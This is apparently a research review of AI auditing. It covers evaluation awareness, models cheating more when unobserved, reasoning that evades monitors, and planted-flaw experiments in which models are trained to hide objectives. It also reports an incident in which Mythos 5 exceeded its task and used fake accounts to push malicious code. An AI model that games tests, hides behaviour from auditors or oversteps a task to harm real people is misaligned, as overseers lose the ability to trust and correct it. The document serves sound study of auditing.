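A model may recognise a test because the user is implausible or a temptation is too convenient. This ability is called evaluation awareness. In an early attempt to measure it, in 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Konrad and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83% and people scored 92%, compared with 50% for guessing, on the measure that Wong and colleagues used for the sepsis alert.

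It has since become very common for models to suspect that they are being tested. In a test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

To show that a model recognises tests, an auditor needs to compare that figure with the rate of false alarms in real use. If the model also considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of its real work, its suspicion would not distinguish tests from real use.

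Even when a model correctly recognises a test, this matters only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model writes that it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 test runs, and nothing goes wrong in any of the 1,000. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, all the runs are informative, and by the 3/n rule the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If suspicion makes the model behave well, only the other 40 runs are informative, and they rule out only failure rates above about 7%. The number of informative runs could be even smaller, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

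The best evidence of a change in behaviour comes from running the same scenario with and without a sign that it is a test. peralice did this with a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used a single environment. The added line may also have worked as a reminder to behave, much like the warnings in Kouremetis's study, instead of changing whether the model took the task for a test. A third version that stated the rules without mentioning a benchmark would help to separate these explanations. The result is still a good reason not to take a low cheating rate in obvious traps at face value. On a standard coding task with flaws that could be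 exploited, Fable 5.2 did cheat.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Reducing evaluation awareness has led to more misbehaviour in some Claude models, but lower awareness has been associated with less misbehaviour in some other developers' models. A model can also try to game a test and fail, as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Forkast, the model was completely wrong about what one test measured in roughly 70% of the samples in which it tried to outguess the testers.

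XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being tested. Either explanation could also apply to the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox scenarios, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which is right.

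### Tests that look like real work

One response is to remove the signs that reveal a test. *Petri 2.0* distinguishes signs that the task requires from signs caused by poor staging. For example, a test of how a model uses unusual authority has to give it that authority, but the user needn't behave implausibly. Anthropic added a model that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that seem unrealistic for rewriting, and staff rewrote the seed instructions by hand. Together these changes cut voiced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%.

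Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most targets, but several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. This drop was more likely due to a change in the test than to better behaviour. Anthropic's staff had made the temptations less prominent, and when they read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed them.

Petri 3.0 has an add-on for coding agents called Dish. It runs the target inside the software that customers use, with the real standing instructions and tools, while the auditor plays the user. Meridian Labs argues that this leaves fewer invented details for the target to notice.

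Researchers can measure an audit's realism by pairing its transcript with one from real use and asking a model which is real. An audit indistinguishable from real use would be picked as real half the time. Anthropic found this measure more reliable than counting how often the target model says it is being tested. In later experiments, the target criticised the auditor's messages before the audit used them. Audit transcripts were then picked as real three times as often for three of four targets, but still less than half the time.

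An auditor can also build a test from records of real use, by cutting off a logged task just before the original model acted and letting the model being tested continue. Everything up to that point is genuine. But logs of ordinary work contain few opportunities for serious misconduct, so the auditor needs many logs or has to add one, which makes the test partly artificial.

Auditors can check a model's internals for unexpressed suspicion that it is being tested. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

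cheema's complaint is that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. That is a fair criticism. A judge who connects an internal signal with a choice is interpreting a single run. To measure the effect, researchers would have to weaken the signal and run the same scenario again. cheema also points out that awareness is harmless if a model behaves the same either way, which Anthropic's published principles for Claude ask it to do.

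In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tried to train models to carry no internal signal of whether they were in a test or in use. The training penalised models when a small classifier could detect this signal in their internal activity. It reduced several kinds of deliberately built-in misbehaviour without a measurable loss of usefulness. In some cases the misbehaviour disappeared while the classifier could still detect the signal, so a detectable signal doesn't prove that a model acts on it. Santos-Grueiro concludes that auditors should use internal checks alongside behavioural tests.

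### What written reasoning can show

Much of the evidence about suspicion comes from the reasoning that models write before they act or answer. A model generates this text in the same way as its answer, so an auditor who reads it is still examining an output. The text can affect the answer because the model uses what it has already written as input when it continues. But the text doesn't necessarily describe the computation inside the model that produces each word.

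Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning includes what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question. If the model switches to the answer the hint suggests, the hint affected it, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Konrad and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models often did not reveal that they had used a hint.

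Models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. When AISI gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). No earlier model in the test had got beyond problems that would take about six minutes. AISI also found that recent models are better at evading monitoring software. Finding a plan to cheat in a model's written reasoning is strong evidence that it had one, but finding no plan there is becoming weaker evidence that it didn't.

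Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and its actions affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

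In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that the people were simulated is therefore a doubtful explanation for the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that auditors treat harmful actions as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

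## Experiments that compare outside and inside methods

When an audit of a model such as Mythos 5 finds nothing, the model may be sound or the audit may be poor, because nobody has a complete list of the model's faults. Researchers remove this doubt with planted-flaw experiments. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, give it to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditors find it. If some auditors can inspect the model's internals and others can only question it, comparing their results also helps to show how much the extra access improves an audit. Researchers often call the altered models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

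### Four teams and one hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the first blind test of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to seek high ratings from the software that scored its answers in training, even when worse answers earned them, and then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it queries.

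The result supports giving auditors more access, but it is weak evidence for interpretability in particular, because the successful teams could search the training data as well as the internals. With only four teams, differences in skill could also easily matter as much as access. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a later test by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

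Tests with human teams are hard to repeat, because skilled auditors are scarce and a team that has learned the answer can't try again.

### An automated auditor and 56 models

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and tested it on 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly preferring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. They trained each behaviour into four models, two using example conversations and two using documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour, using a stronger method on half of them.

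The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was auditing and set that model's standing instructions, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 for each audited model.

The test is generous because the agent gets ten guesses and could succeed even if nine were wrong. The agent also knew there was something to find, and every model it examined had a planted behaviour. The success rates are still useful for comparing tools, but they don't show how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about a sound model.

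| What the agent had besides basic chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of automated audits with Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty (internal) | 22.3% |

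In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. The agent can also make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or drop the chat format and give it raw text to complete. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as an assistant may reveal it in these other situations. The helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results.

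Sheshadri and colleagues class these tools as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs. But a public chat window accepts only the user's messages, so an auditor needs a copy of the model or a developer's interface that accepts the other inputs the tools require. A journalist with a trial account would therefore have less access than even the basic agent, which could set the model's standing instructions.

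The researchers also tried five internal tools. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into components that people can label. The logit lens converts activity from partway through the computation into the words it would predict. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activity in words. The last two tools steer the model by adding a pattern to its activity, such as one associated with honest answers, so the agent can compare replies with and without it.

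How much the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models that learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the agents' success rate rose from 40.2% with basic chat to an average of 46.9% with an internal tool. For models that learned from conversations and had the same concealment training, the rate was about 34% either way. After the stronger concealment training, agents did worse with internal tools than with basic chat, by 3.5 percentage points on one group of models and 3.8 on the other.

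The black-box tools' lead also varied across the groups of models. With the helper, text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups that had learned from documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the models that had learned from conversations. Text completion makes a model continue raw text, so it is well suited to finding something the model learned from raw text. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool beat basic chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

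AuditBench is good evidence that well-organised questioning can beat the internal tools available in early 2026. It is weaker evidence about which tool would work best on a fault that arose naturally, because the ranking depends heavily on how the model acquired the behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports a contrary case in which outside tests revealed nothing unless the auditors knew whom the model favoured, while reading the training data, a form of outside-the-box access, exposed the problem.

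### Why good evidence often didn't help

Tools often produced a useful clue that didn't lead the agent to the answer. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. When the agent could choose the first words of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. The helper solved much of this problem by automatically trying many different prompts.

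Some tools distracted the agents from better methods. Agents that read summaries of the Petri audits questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with basic chat. They found that a model was withholding information to protect animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for basic chat. The summaries did help agents find a model's habit of deferring to users who were wrong, in 41 runs instead of 17. Steering models towards honesty made the audits worse overall, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agents spent their time investigating them.

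The agent also had trouble turning a clue into a specific guess. When given impossible programming problems, some of the models wrote the expected test results into the code. The sparse autoencoder picked out components related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. It had the same trouble with outside evidence. The Petri summaries clearly described a model that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

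In other cases a tool made a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with basic chat, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle, and 15 with either prefilling or text completion with a helper. No internal tool helped with the models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. But when the agent made these models write the user's messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

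A more capable agent might use internal evidence better, but it might also ask better questions. AuditBench used only one investigator, so it can't show which improvement would be larger.

### How closely planted flaws resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training a model on a narrow subject, whereas a natural flaw can develop gradually from training on many subjects. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training tends to change a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, so planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. This should give internal tools an advantage on AuditBench, which makes their results there look worse.

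On the other hand, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a flaw can damage the rest of the model, and that some internal methods work less well on damaged models. They compared altered models with the originals on general knowledge, ordinary conversation, and how natural their reasoning and internal activity were. All 11 earlier projects they reviewed had measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none had fully reported whether the model could still hold a normal conversation.

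One set of re-examined models made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule. On average, 80 of these models kept 86% of the original model's score for conversation but only 47% of its score for natural reasoning. When someone asked one of them to explain a decision, it gave no reason, because it was trained to produce a single word. An auditor who questions such a model will learn little because of its training, not because it is good at hiding its rule.

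Wang and colleagues retrained the models on the same rules with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models, the correlation between scores on a knowledge test and the success of the logit lens was 0.76. These are correlations, and the logit lens was only one of nine tools in the retraining experiment. Still, a laboratory that tests a tool only on damaged models could wrongly conclude that the tool doesn't work. A laboratory could also wrongly conclude that a tool works, because some models trained on documents had internal traces that revealed the subject of their training.

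To limit both problems, Wang and colleagues suggest blending the altered model with the original:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(altered)

W stands for the model's weights and q for the share of the change to keep. At q = 1 the model has the full planted behaviour and all the damage, and at q = 0 it is the original model. A value in between may keep most of the behaviour with less damage. The researchers tried this on models with planted medical biases, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. A medical model could plausibly pick up such a bias from its training data.

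A model that stays close to the original may still differ from one that acquired the same fault by accident. A company could test this more directly by keeping a model in which it found a natural fault and giving it to outside auditors before announcing what the fault was.

### Hiring bias that returned with realistic details

Auditors can study fairness without planting a bias in the model, because two applicants with the same qualifications should get the same decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used matched résumés to compare a written instruction with a change to the model's internals as remedies for bias.

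The researchers told several models to screen job applicants and added one of four instructions against discrimination. With simple prompts, the instructions reduced the bias to almost nothing. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

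The effect was hard to predict. With Meta's company description and yes-or-no answers, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, and adding the 10% rule brought them back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the description's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps remained after they deleted that language.

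Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the bias. The researchers examined the 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned either one.

They then edited the internals of four open models. For race, they averaged a model's activity over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages as a direction, u. The edit moves every applicant to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

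v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the model's activity before the edit, v′ is its activity after the edit, and b is the midpoint. Suppose the texts about white people average 4 along this direction and those about Black people average −2. The midpoint is 1, so the edit sets every applicant's value to 1 and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged.

The edit usually cut the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only sign of race in a résumé was membership of a university's alumni group, even though the researchers had found the direction using a different set of texts. Changing the internal signal changed the decisions, which is much better evidence that the models used race than a classifier's success in detecting it would be. On a general knowledge test, two of the edited models lost less than half a point, and the others lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

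In this study, the matched résumés revealed the bias and later confirmed that the edit had worked, but making the edit required access to the model's internals. An employer who rents a commercial model can repeat the résumé test but can't make the edit.

### Changing race and gender inside the model

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) used internal access to look for bias related to a chosen attribute. They removed explicit mentions of the attribute from a prompt, reset the model's internal signal for it to neutral, and then moved the signal in small steps from one extreme to the other. If the model's decisions change as the signal moves, they depend on the signal. The sensitivity score is the slope of the line relating the decision to the signal's strength.

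The researchers compared an internal test with an ordinary black-box test on four invented tasks. For university admissions and medical questions, both tests mostly found little bias. The results differed more for credit scoring. When the researchers changed the applicant's gender in the text, Llama 3.1's predictions of bad credit differed by less than 1 point. The internal test gave a sensitivity of about 5 points, with male applicants getting the worse prediction.

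In the judicial task, the model decided whether to convict someone based only on a sample of the person's speech. The researchers ran each kind of test in two ways. In the table, a plus sign means the model convicted more often when the speaker seemed Black, and a minus sign means it convicted less often.

| Model | Outside: speaker's dialect | Outside: race stated | Inside: signal from dialect texts | Inside: signal from texts on racial identity |
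|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | +3.21 | +2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | +6.61 | +6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | +2.25 | +1.75 |
| Saul-7B | +2.91 | −14.70 | +19.66 | +4.62 |

Cyberey and colleagues conclude that the internal test is more robust, since its results never changed sign. But for Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, one version of the internal test gave a score four times as high as the other. The sizes of the inside and outside results are also hard to compare, because one is a slope and the other is a gap between two groups of defendants.

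The outside tests can be right despite the opposite signs in the table, because the models did convict Black speakers less often when a prompt stated the speaker's race. The models may respond differently to an explicit mention of race than to indirect clues, and a court would need to know which its documents contain. The internal test is more useful as a warning. In a further check, Cyberey and colleagues gave models inputs with stronger indirect clues to gender, and the black-box results moved towards the internal ones. An auditor could use an internal test to choose an attribute to investigate, then write realistic cases to find out whether that attribute affects decisions.

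### Detecting a hazard without acting on it

Removing the influence of race worked well in the hiring study. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make a model act on useful information it already contained. They used 400 medical messages and invented cases, of which doctors had judged 144 hazardous. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged only 65 of these (45%), yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 98.2%.

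The paper subtracts 45 from 98.2 and reports a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its behaviour. Konrad and colleagues repeat the figure in their argument against making internal evidence decisive. But the two numbers measure different things. The 45% is the share of hazards the model flagged, while the 98.2% is how often the classifier scores a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, the same measure Wong and colleagues used for the sepsis alert. A fair comparison would set the classifier's threshold so that it raised as many false alarms as the model did, and then count the hazards each one caught.

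The mix of cases may also have made the classifier's task easier. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patients' messages. A classifier that only told invented cases from real ones would score about 83%. The model's internals probably contain information that it doesn't use in its answers, but the 53-point figure is a poor measure of how much.

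The attempts at correction are more informative. Basu and colleagues tried four methods on two models:

- In Steerling-8B, a model built around labelled medical concepts, changing the concepts related to hazards fixed 17 of 85 missed cases but spoiled 25 of 47 correct ones. Changing random concepts did about as well.
- In Qwen, amplifying the hazard-related components found by a sparse autoencoder changed no decisions at all.
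- Altering Qwen's activity at the layer where correct and missed cases differed most fixed 6 missed cases and spoiled 6 correct ones.
- Pushing Qwen's activity strongly in the direction that separated correct from missed cases fixed 19 of 79 missed cases and spoiled 4 of 65 correct ones.

The last method would raise the number of hazards flagged from 65 to 80, or 56% of the total, leaving 64 undetected. Both models were small, and the researchers trained the sparse autoencoder only on text from the 400 cases, so better tools might do more. Even so, a hospital couldn't assume that finding the relevant information inside a model would let it correct the model's answers. It might do better to test the classifier on new patients' messages and then use it as a separate alarm.

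### Internal evidence in audit reports

An auditor also has to explain the evidence to someone else. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested whether internal evidence improves a written report. A language model wrote reports on 60 passages from laws and policies on AI, and each report had to support its findings with evidence. For each passage, Yoo kept the instructions the same and varied the evidence across ten conditions, for 600 reports in total. The internal evidence described the activity of a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. Reviewers scored the reports from four of the conditions on a scale of 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except in the last column.

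| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and selected quotations | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Reports with internal evidence cited about ten items each, while reports with notes and quotations cited about four. The reports with internal evidence looked better documented, but reviewers found their claims less well supported. Reports that combined both kinds of evidence were slightly more useful, though they also had far more material to draw on.

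In the fourth condition, Yoo gave the report writer internal evidence from the wrong passage without telling it. The writer cited almost as many items as before. In 39 of the 60 reports, the findings were largely correct even though the writer seriously misused the irrelevant evidence. Only 3 of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak. The writer could find the right answer in the passage itself, and the citations only made the report look more thorough.

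The study doesn't show that internal evidence is useless, since these audits were about the meaning of a text that the report writer could read. In an audit for deception, there may be no such text. The report writer was also a small model, and a human expert might have noticed the mismatch. But a regulator who receives a report full of internal evidence could use Yoo's control by swapping in evidence from another case and checking whether the conclusions change.

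### A change of priorities at Anthropic

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a new focus on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress by experiment.

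Anthropic's decision does not mean that it favours judging models by behaviour alone. Lindsey expects outputs and written reasoning to become less informative as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and cites Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra as examples. The company also needs to explain incidents such as Mythos 5's attacks on real people and systems, and outputs alone may not reveal what led to them.

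The team has therefore stopped waiting for a complete explanation and is relying more on partial ones. Barez and colleagues are unsure whether current internal methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural methods handle poorly. Anthropic already builds monitors for its models using tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.
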